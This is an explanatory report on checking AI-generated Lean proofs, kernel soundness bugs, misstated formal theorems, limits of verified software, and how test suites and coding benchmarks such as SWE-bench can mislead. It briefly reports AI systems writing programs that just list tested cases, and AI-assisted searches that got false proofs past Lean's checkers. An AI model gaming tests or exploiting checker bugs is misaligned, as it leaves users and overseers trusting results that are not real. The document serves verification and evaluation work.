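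Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Does it prove that exact statement? And does it exploit a flaw in Lean? On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, who build and use the software, answered all four in Alpöge's favour in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

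#### Matching the statement

Alpöge did not write the definition of what he had to prove. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the year before. In words, it reads: for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement sets that point aside.)

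The theorem in Alpöge's main file is `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`. The name after the colon is Mathlib's statement, which is a type, and the name before it is his proof, a value of that type. But the same name could refer to a different definition. Somewhere in 17 million lines, a generator might redefine the zeta function so that the theorem became trivial.

To rule this out, members of the community wrote a separate file containing the statement, a placeholder for the proof, and no imports except Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge had proved the statement in that file. The comparison covered five theorems, including one that extends the hypothesis to Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, but not to wider classes of function. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for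 the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a log he kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also reports that his 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

#### The axioms

A proof can also assume what it should prove. Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends, and for all five theorems Sutherland found only Lean's three standard ones. The first, `propext`, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second, `Classical.choice`, supplies a member of any collection that has at least one. The third, `Quot.sound`, lets mathematicians treat equivalent things as equal once they have grouped them, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof also counts as an axiom, so a gap anywhere in the argument would have appeared in the list.

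#### The checkers

Sutherland recorded the following results on the day of the release, in a version of the log last updated at 22:05 UTC.

| Check | Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | 16:43 | no errors |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | about 18:17 | all accepted |
| nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, on the full export | 19:05 | accepted in 27 min 42 s, on 80 threads |
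| con-leche, latest version, on the full export | 21:19 | accepted in 3 min 15 s, on 64 threads |
| con-leche, comparing the statements | 21:19 | all five matched |
| lean4lean, another checker, file by file | about 21:55 | all accepted |
| Older con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean | n/a | declined, because they lacked a feature that the proof uses |
| Lean's kernel on the full export | n/a | still running |
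| comparator, from start to finish | n/a | still running |

A thread is one of several streams of work that a computer runs at the same time. Five files at first exceeded lean4lean's default step limit, but passed when Sutherland raised it. The two refusals came from older programs that could not process the proof at all, so neither was a rejection.

The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. Downloading it saves a sceptic from compiling 17 million lines, which can take more memory than an ordinary computer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Sutherland estimates that con-leche can check the exported Riemann proof with about 50 gigabytes of memory. The export is also safer because it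 contains only data. Lean source files can run programs while they compile, so malicious code in them could in theory interfere with a check.

Con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof that they never accept a proof of a false statement, if set theory is consistent. Breitner wrote con-leche after people had used AI to find a series of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers earlier that year.

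Accounts differ on which checks had finished when. The communities' statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel and con-ron among the programs that had checked the exported proof. The previous evening, Sutherland's log had listed the kernel's check as unfinished and con-ron as unable to read the proof, and iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* reports that Sutherland's run of the kernel on the full export was still running on 22 November. Other people may have completed both checks on other machines, since the communities thank many volunteers for the use of theirs. The discrepancy matters little, because by the end of the first day Lean's kernel had already accepted every file separately and two other checkers had accepted the whole export.

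Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also used it to repeat the main checks at the University of Waterloo, and found no errors. Anthropic's AI thus helped both to produce the proof and to check it. This is not the serious weakness it would be if Claude had been asked for its opinion, because Claude ran programs whose results do not depend on it. Both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the work, and dozens of people also compiled the code and obtained the same exported file.

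### Certified before anyone understood it

Buzzard, who took part in the verification, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians now know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Claude had also written an account in ordinary language, but it was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge thought it too unreadable to publish.

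The certificate is still useful. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now drop that condition without knowing why the hypothesis holds. But they still lack whatever the argument could teach them, and the kernel's check can't show how much of it is new. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford thought at first glance that the argument used "completely different ingredients" from earlier AI work on the zeta function. His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques.

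By 22 November, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explaining the proof, written with the help of three AI systems and limited to the zeta function itself. The draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, but proves none of them outright. Readers must still rely on Lean for the hardest part.

A proof that people can read is not necessarily better established than one they cannot. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes another claimed proof of the generalised hypothesis, which became public on the same day as the Lean proof. Alessandro Masullo had written this 940-page proof without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, who had posted it, added that several people using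 AI models had reported problems in the argument. Conrad had not settled whether Masullo was right after months of reading, while the Lean proof had passed its main checks within a day.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, will consider an award only after the solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). A formal check tests whether a proof is correct, but it can't replace publication or the waiting period.

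### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. To check the rest, a reader has to follow the argument or trust the model. OpenAI has since retracted three of the manuscripts without Lean code because of a sign error, a faulty step that Lean's kernel would have rejected.

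A paper can come with Lean code even though Lean hasn't checked its main result. Buzzard reports on Xena that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard expects the code to pass his four tests, but as of November nobody had applied them systematically to the release.

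Written papers do have the advantage that people can read them. One of OpenAI's results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which the model explained in 199 pages. Researchers have complained that AI systems explain their arguments badly, but Keating and others could read this paper and recognise many familiar ideas in it, which nobody could do with Alpöge's 17 million lines.

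Publishing a paper with a formal proof can offer both understanding and certainty only if the two contain the same argument. Torres lists a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's announced result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean may repair it or prove the theorem another way. The kernel would then rightly accept the formal proof, but a mathematician reading the paper could still be studying an argument that doesn't work.

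## What can still be wrong when a proof assistant accepts a proof?

A theorem that Lean has accepted can still be wrong or misleading. The kernel may contain a bug, or the software around it may display a result that the kernel never established. The formal statement may also be true without meaning what its author intended, and this is the hardest fault for software to detect.

### Bugs in the kernel

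On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the proof was wrong. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and the separate checker nanoda did not detect the error either.

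In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' explanation. Lean's users can define their own data types, and the kernel has to check each definition. In one complicated kind of definition, the kernel dropped a piece before checking it. Nanoda did check that piece, but an unrelated fault meant it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. The disproof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that nanoda wrongly accepted. Both faults were programming mistakes, not errors in Lean's rules of logic.

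| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21 July | Nanoda receives a fix for its bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported |
| 22 July | Lean 4.32.1 repairs a different kernel bug |
| 25 July | Kumar publishes the disproof, which passes Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda |
| 28 July | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of False and reports the bug; the developers post a fix an hour later and release Lean 4.32.2 |
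| 10 August | Lean 4.33.0 repairs further kernel bugs |

*False* is a statement that should have no proof, and anyone who can prove it can prove anything else. A refutation of a famous conjecture attracts suspicion, but the same bug could have been used to prove a false lemma that everyone expected to be true. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the bug worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. The August notes from Lean (2026) list five soundness bugs, which could let a false theorem through, including two that the July releases had already fixed. The Collatz bug and one other could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker.

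### How much a second checker adds

Seven weeks before the Collatz disproof, slides from Lean (2026) correctly explained that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But both kernels agreed on the disproof, so comparing them could not expose a bug.

Suppose two checkers each accept one in every thousand flawed proofs. If their faults are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million, but if they have the same fault, both will accept one in a thousand and the second checker adds nothing. These figures apply only to proofs with accidental flaws, because someone searching for a false proof that passes doesn't pick proofs at random. If she can combine bugs, as in the Collatz disproof, she needs to find one in each program. When the second bug is as hard to find as the first, the second checker doubles her work instead of multiplying it by a thousand.

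The second checker was still useful. The latest version of nanoda already had the fix for its own bug when Kumar published, so anyone who ran that version would have caught the error. It is still odd that the two bugs came to light so close together. According to skybrian's quotations, Kumar believes it was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner suggested that AI models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs, which would explain the timing.

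AI systems can carry out this kind of search. In an experiment in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, found seven proofs of False in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, and none in Lean's official kernel. By July, Patrick Hulin had found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model from OpenAI. A failed search may therefore reflect the searcher's limits as well as the kernel's soundness. Machine Logic notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle.

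Two checkers are more likely to share faults if one was derived from the other. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes nanoda as an independent program that takes a different approach from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel, probably shares some of its bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean did have the Collatz bug. Because it is less independent, its acceptance of the Riemann proof adds less assurance than nanoda's.

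The Lean Kernel Arena also tests its checkers. It had five in February 2026. By late November it had 36, some of them variants of one another, and ran them all on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Twenty-seven, including the official kernel and nanoda, accepted none of the invalid proofs. The other nine accepted between one and six each. One of these, vow-lean-kernel, accepted two invalid proofs, although Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* calls it "sound-by-construction" on what it accepts.

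The nine entries' errors overlap. One invalid proof got past six of them. Judging by their names, those six include two pairs of variants, which leaves four separate projects. Taking the variant with more errors from each pair, the four accepted 6, 5, 3 and 2 invalid proofs. If those errors had fallen at random among the 97 tests, the chance that some test would fool all four would be

97 × (6/97) × (5/97) × (3/97) × (2/97) ≈ 1/5,000.

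So different programmers, working in different languages, seem to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of Lean's rules. The tests are not a random sample, since the people who write them look for difficult cases, but anyone trying to fool a checker does the same.

Another problem is that nobody has fully settled what a checker should do. Breitner (2026) wrote in *Lean Kernel Arena* that the specification for external checkers was unclear and that their authors had little to rely on except the official kernel. An author who treats that kernel's behaviour as the standard may copy its mistakes. The arena now has a separate category for borderline cases, which a checker may accept or reject without losing marks.

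### Proving that the checker is correct

Another response is to write a formal proof about the checker itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented lean4lean as the first complete alternative to the official kernel. The checker ran 20% to 50% slower but could check all of Mathlib. Carneiro wrote it in Lean, which let him use Lean to prove parts of the kernel correct. A partial proof doesn't rule out bugs in the parts it doesn't cover, and lean4lean still had the Collatz bug two years later.

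Breitner's kernel con-leche has a proof that it never accepts a false statement if set theory is consistent, an assumption most of mathematics already relies on. Something has to check that proof, and it would be circular to rely on con-leche alone. Other kernels can check it too, which reduces the reliance on any one kernel, but some trust in the kernels is still needed. The proof also covers only con-leche's source code, not the compiler, operating system and processor needed to run it. In the arena, con-leche made no errors but declined 9 of the 247 tests.

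These assumptions are less worrying than an unverified kernel. A faulty processor or compiler is unlikely to fail by accident in exactly the way that lets a particular false proof through. But a determined attacker could look for such a failure, just as she could look for a bug in the kernel.

### The software around the kernel

The Lean manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible precaution whatever the AI system was trying to do, because a program that tries thousands of ways to get a proof accepted may find one that its user never intended. The manual describes four increasingly strong checks.

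| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | Catches gaps in the proof of this theorem | The imported files and any axioms in them |
| List of axioms | Catches gaps and added axioms anywhere the theorem depends on | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
| lean4checker | Catches code that slips a theorem past the kernel | The format of the compiled files, and that no code has taken over the computer |
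| comparator | Catches code that changes what the statement means or attacks the computer | The kernel, comparator, its isolated environment, and the user's own statement |

Lean's blue check marks can mislead because they show only that the theorem follows from everything the file and its imports declare. They still appear if one of those declarations is an axiom that assumes the theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a comic demonstration. Its screenshot shows the marks beside a tiny proof of the theorem, in a version of Lean that had the July and August kernel repairs.

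The proof relied on *native evaluation*, a shortcut for long calculations. Lean runs compiled code instead of having the kernel work from the definitions, then adds an axiom stating that the result is right. Trail of Bits, using GPT-5.6, had found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its definition in an extreme case. This disagreement produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel had made no error, since the conclusion did follow from the false axiom. Listing the proof's axioms would have revealed an extra one beside Lean's three standard ones. The developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and repaired the rest within five days.

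Programs in a Lean file can also interfere with the checking of its proofs, because they run in the same process as the kernel and can tamper with data the kernel relies on. Hulin's bug could be exploited only this way. The notes for the 22 July release from Lean (2026) point out that such programs already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug created no new danger. Checking the compiled files afterwards, as lean4checker does, is safer but not sufficient, because lean4checker relies on the files having a valid format and an attacker can forge them.

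This is why comparator and the arena's checkers work on an exported copy of the proof. Comparator builds the project in an isolated environment, where hostile code can do little damage, and writes the definitions and proof objects to a file. A program outside that environment then reads the file as data, without running anything in it. Breitner calls this "a nice safe walled garden", in which the checker's author only has to ask whether a text file contains a good proof or a bad one. This process did not catch the Collatz bug because the fault was in the proof object itself and did not depend on hostile code running during the check.

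But the exported file is practically unreadable. In the arena discussion, James Hanson gave the example of a basic fact about addition, *n* + (*m* + 1) = (*n* + *m*) + 1, whose export is 572 lines long with the definitions it needs. Anyone who wants to know what a theorem means therefore has to read the statement elsewhere. Comparator relies on the user's own copy of the statement, and if that copy is wrong, comparator will confirm a proof of the wrong statement.

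### Theorems that do not mean what their authors intended

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In other words, for every number *n* there is a prime *p* greater than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. A careless translation into Lean might be:

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

The signs ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "there is". This statement has a one-line proof, which chooses *p* = 3 for every *n*, because 3 and 5 are both prime. The kernel and every other checker are right to accept it. The translator has left out `p > n`, the condition that makes the problem hard.

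Other misstatements are harder to notice. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows, so a theorem about even primes greater than 2 could conclude that 1 equals 2. Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a familiar formula. For the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Division by zero also gives 0. A formula copied symbol by symbol from a textbook may therefore be true in Lean only because of these conventions.

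The fault can even lie in the original source. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of open problems, many of which volunteers have translated into Lean. Problem 124 asks when every large enough number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases. In late 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the formal statement to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, which produced a proof within hours. The proof was correct, but Erdős had published the problem in more than one form, and Aristotle had proved an easier one, which counts 1 as a power of every base. The harder form, which excludes 1, was still open afterwards. Because the translation followed a published version, comparing the two would not have revealed the difference to someone who didn't know which question mathematicians cared about.

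Errors are common when AI systems translate mathematics into formal statements, a task called *autoformalisation*. In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that an early model, Codex, translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle. Reported results for later systems were far better, but the measurements depended on formal statements that could also be wrong. In 2025 Azim Ospanov and colleagues examined miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems with formal versions, and found discrepancies between the ordinary and formal versions of more than half the problems. Published accuracies at the time were 97% for translating the problems and 69% for proving the formal versions. At those rates, using one system to translate the problems and another to prove the translations would have produced proofs of the right statement for about 67% of the problems (0.97 × 0.69),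 but the actual figure was about 36%.

Software can help find misstated theorems and definitions. It can search for a case that satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions, and finding one shows that they don't contradict each other. Two people can translate the same theorem separately and try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. People can also test a definition by proving familiar facts about it. But the two translators may have misread the theorem in the same way, and AI models that judge translations can share errors too. None of these methods compares the formal statement with what its author meant, because that exists only in ordinary language and in people's understanding of it.

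For the Riemann hypothesis, this last step required someone to confirm that Mathlib's zeta function is the one Riemann studied, though nobody had to read the 17 million lines of proof. Mathlib includes a proof that its function equals the usual infinite sum, 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* and so on, wherever the real part of *s* is greater than 1. The hypothesis concerns points outside that region, where the sum does not converge. A reader therefore has to know that only one function extends the sum smoothly to the rest of the plane, except at 1, and that Mathlib contains a proof that its function has the required smoothness. This is far less work than finding or reading the proof, but a clerk could not do it by following a list of instructions.

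The people who most depend on a formal statement may be the least able to read it. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, noticed that hobbyists had begun to use Lean to show that their proofs were correct, and that established mathematicians were having AI systems convert their written proofs to Lean, especially when they didn't know Lean well. Even experts may not catch every error quickly. The LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* offers a wager that, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a seemingly significant result will pass comparator and withstand at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers before someone finds a flaw. The flaw could be a subtle misstatement or a bug in Lean. The wager is a reasonable measure of how much work remains after comparator has finished, though it isn't evidence that such a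 proof will appear.

### Verified software

Proof assistants can also check proofs about programs. A *verified* program comes with a proof that it meets its specification for every input. The proof describes an idealised program running on an idealised machine, so it may not protect users where the real program or machine differs.

An old example is Jon Bentley's proof on paper, in the programming book *Programming Pearls*, that binary search is correct. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle and discarding the half that can't contain it. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that the version he had written for Java had contained a bug for about nine years. It calculated the middle position by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. Bentley's proof was sound for numbers without a maximum, but Java's ordinary whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647, and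 larger sums wrap round to negative ones. If the ends are at positions 1,500,000,000 and 1,600,000,000, the sum becomes −1,194,967,296 and the program looks for an entry at a negative position.

Compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a processor, provide a fairer test of what a formal proof can do. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random programs in the language C, ran each through several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 compiler bugs. They also found errors in CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues had verified in Rocq. Some were in parts that the proof didn't cover. Others came from a description of the PowerPC processor that omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. In the verified middle of the compiler, however, Yang's team used six years of processor time and found none of the errors that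 they had found in every other compiler.

A specification can also omit something that users need. Researchers had proved that the procedure for joining a protected Wi-Fi network keeps the encryption key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protection by tricking devices into installing the same key again, which let an attacker decrypt traffic without learning the key. The theorem remained true because it didn't cover when a device should install its key. More recently, a tester searching for bugs in a program verified in Lean found two, both outside the code that the proofs covered. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

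The same pattern appears in distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were in the unverified code connecting the systems to the network and disk, and the rest were in the specifications and verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Fonseca's team then wrote tests aimed at the boundaries of the verified code, which automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

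## What does a passing test suite show?

Fonseca's tests caught bugs in systems that researchers had formally verified. Most programs have no proof, and their developers rely mainly on tests. A *unit test* is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

### Four tests and a wrong program

Suppose a programmer needs a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar a leap year is divisible by 4, but a year ending in 00 counts only if it is divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. She writes four tests in the language Python, each of which reports an error if the two sides differ:

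```
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
assert is_leap(2026) == False
```

A colleague who has forgotten about centuries writes the function. The sign % gives the remainder after a division.

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

It passes all four tests, but it is wrong for the three years in every 400 that end in 00 and are not divisible by 400, such as 1900 and 2100. The test for 2000 checks a century year but does not catch the error, because 2000 is a leap year under both the correct rule and the incomplete one.

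The mistake gets through because the tests are only a partial specification. The calendar rule determines 4,000 answers for the years 1 to 4000, and the tests check four of them, so 2^3,996 yes-or-no functions would pass. One of these answers yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for every other year. A human programmer would be unlikely to write that by accident, so people who see a suite pass usually assume that the program also behaves sensibly on untested inputs. Because that assumption depends on who wrote the program, a test suite is a less independent verifier than Lean's kernel. The assumption does not hold when a program is written only to pass the tests, and developers have caught AI systems writing programs that do little more than list the tested cases.

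The programmer could test a function this small on every year from 1 to 4000, which would settle whether it is correct for those years. Most functions have too many possible inputs for this. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers, an ordinary size on modern computers, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

### How many random tests are enough?

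A tester who can't try every input can try a random sample. Suppose a bug shows on a fraction *q* of inputs. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *q*)^*n*

The leap-year bug shows on 3 years in 400, so *q* = 0.0075. Four tests on random years would all miss it 97% of the time, a hundred would all miss it 47% of the time, and a thousand would all miss it about once in 1,900 attempts. For a rarer bug with *q* = 0.001, a thousand tests leave a chance of 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, that the bug goes unnoticed. Getting that chance down to 5% takes about 3,000 tests, or about 3/*q* in general.

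Even very small values of *q* can matter. If people use a service a hundred million times a day, a bug with *q* = 0.000001 will cause about a hundred failures a day, and a million random tests would have a 37% chance of missing it.

Freivalds's check of a matrix product needs only twenty rounds because a wrong product has at least a one-in-two chance of failing each round, whatever the error. Nothing guarantees that a bug in a program will show on half of the inputs, or on any other fixed share. The tester doesn't know *q*, the share of inputs on which the program fails, and after *n* tests without a failure she can conclude only that *q* is unlikely to be much above 3/*n*.

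Even that conclusion holds only if she draws inputs the way users do. The leap-year bug has *q* = 0.0075 when every year from 1 to 4000 is equally likely, but *q* is zero for a hotel's booking system that only handles years from 1901 to 2099, and one for an archivist cataloguing letters from 1900. Random inputs can also miss things that users often do. Suppose a program that merges two customer records fails when both have the same ten-digit number. Two random ten-digit numbers match once in ten billion pairs, but a user can produce a match by selecting the same customer twice. An attacker who has found an input that fails will use it every time.

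Tests written by hand aren't random either, which helps if the writer knows where programs tend to go wrong. One test for 1900 catches a mistake that tests of a hundred random years miss almost half the time. But the writer may have the same blind spot as the programmer. If she has also forgotten the rule about centuries, she won't think of testing 1900, or will write down `True` as the expected result.

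### Who knows the right answer?

Every such test needs a test oracle to supply the right answer. For the year 1900, the oracle is a person who knows the calendar rule, and she has to know as much as whoever writes the function. Similarly, working out the expected income tax for a test case takes the same knowledge of tax law as programming the calculation. Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, as with a simulation of two colliding galaxies. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable".

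A tester can often recognise the right output of a program she couldn't write. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, includes the tests for a function that extracts part of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. In one test, the text consists of emoji of a tulip, a family of four and a pointing hand, and the function has to return the middle one. Anyone can see that this is the family. Writing the function is harder because a computer stores that emoji as seven separate codes, which the function must keep together.

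Some tests don't need an expected answer for each input. In a *round trip*, the program undoes its own work and the tester compares the result with the original input. If she compresses a file and decompresses it, she should get the same file back, and she can check this without understanding the compression. A round trip misses errors that both halves share. Suppose a program converts dates into day numbers, counted from 1970, and converts them back, using the faulty leap-year function both ways. Every real date comes back unchanged, even though the day numbers for dates after February 2100 are too high.

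She can also compare the program with a slow but simple reference version. A fast route planner is hard to write, but a program that tries every route is easy, and on a network of eight or nine towns she can run both. MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, uses existing software as the reference. AI models rebuild 25 programs without seeing the source code, and their versions must reproduce the originals' output exactly, including on tests that the models never see. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the best model solved 56% of the tasks, and models typically passed at least 90% of the tests even on tasks they failed. A copy can therefore pass most of its tests and still be unable to replace the original.

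The reference version has to be right, or at least make different mistakes from the code being tested. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, an error Microsoft deliberately copied from an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, to keep files compatible. A tester who compared the faulty function with Excel for the year 1900 would find that they agree.

A *property test* checks a property that must hold for every input. For example, a sorting program's output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the same items as the input. These two properties define sorting completely, and checking them takes no knowledge of how to sort. Tools such as Hypothesis, for Python, generate random inputs and search for one that breaks a property, so a tester can run thousands of tests without working out any expected results. Property tests can also help check the simulation of the colliding galaxies, which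 should keep their total energy almost constant.

Most properties are weaker than the pair that defines sorting. A program that always returns an empty list passes the test for ascending order. Leap years repeat every 400 years, so `is_leap(y)` and `is_leap(y + 400)` must return the same value, but the faulty function passes that test too. A stronger property exposes the fault: any 400 consecutive years must include exactly 97 leap years. The faulty function gives 100, but a tester who knows the correct number probably also knows the rule about centuries.

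### Planting bugs to test the tests

A tester can find out how much a suite leaves open by planting bugs and counting how many it catches. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy. If a changed copy, called a *mutant*, passes every test, the suite may have a gap. Here is a correct version of the leap-year function:

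```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The four tests from the start of the example have the following effect on six mutants.

| Change to the correct function | Tests that catch it |
|---|---|
| Replace `year % 4` with `year % 2` | 2026 |
| Replace `and` with `or` | 2023 and 2026 |
| Replace `!= 0` with `== 0` | 2024 |
| Remove `or year % 400 == 0` | 2000 |
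| Remove `and` and everything after it | none |
| Replace `400` with `200` | none |

The suite catches four of the six mutants. One of the two it misses drops everything from `and` onwards, which gives the forgetful colleague's program. The other, with `200`, gives the right answer for 1900 but the wrong one for 1800. A test for 1900 would therefore catch only the first, while a test for 1800 would catch both.

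A surviving mutant doesn't always mean that a test is missing. If the tool replaces `year % 100` with `year % 25`, the function still gives the same answers, because a number divisible by both 4 and 25 is divisible by 100. No test can catch this mutant. A person has to check the surviving mutants because no tool can recognise every such case, for much the same reason that no tool can decide for every program whether it halts.

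Mutation testing also works only on existing code, so it can't plant a bug in a line that nobody wrote. If a tool changed the 4 in the colleague's faulty function to 5, or `==` to `!=`, the four tests would catch both mutants, and the suite would get a perfect score even though the program is wrong.

### Tests that reject correct code

AI developers use test suites to measure their models, so they have a reason to audit the suites. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, collects problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with the *pull request* (a proposed change to the code) that fixed it. A model receives the description of the problem and the old code, but not the tests. Its change, or *patch*, must pass tests that failed before the human fix, without breaking tests that passed before. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699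 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI's model o3 had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% the tests were too narrow because they required particular implementation details, in 18.8% the tests were too wide because they covered behaviour that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

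One problem was to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The human solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by that name. The name wasn't in the problem description, so a correct patch that called its function anything else failed before the tests checked what it did. Another problem came from a pull request that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covered only one fault but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

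Both examples are false rejections. The audit is much less informative about false acceptances because OpenAI sampled only the 138 problems that o3 kept failing. Models tend to pass a problem if its tests accept wrong patches, so such a problem is unlikely to be in the sample. For the same reason, 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. It is 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and OpenAI didn't check the other 362 in this audit.

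A model can also pass an unfair test because its training data contained the answer. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the human-written fix or details of the task description for at least some tasks.

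OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and inspecting failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures omit any faults there.

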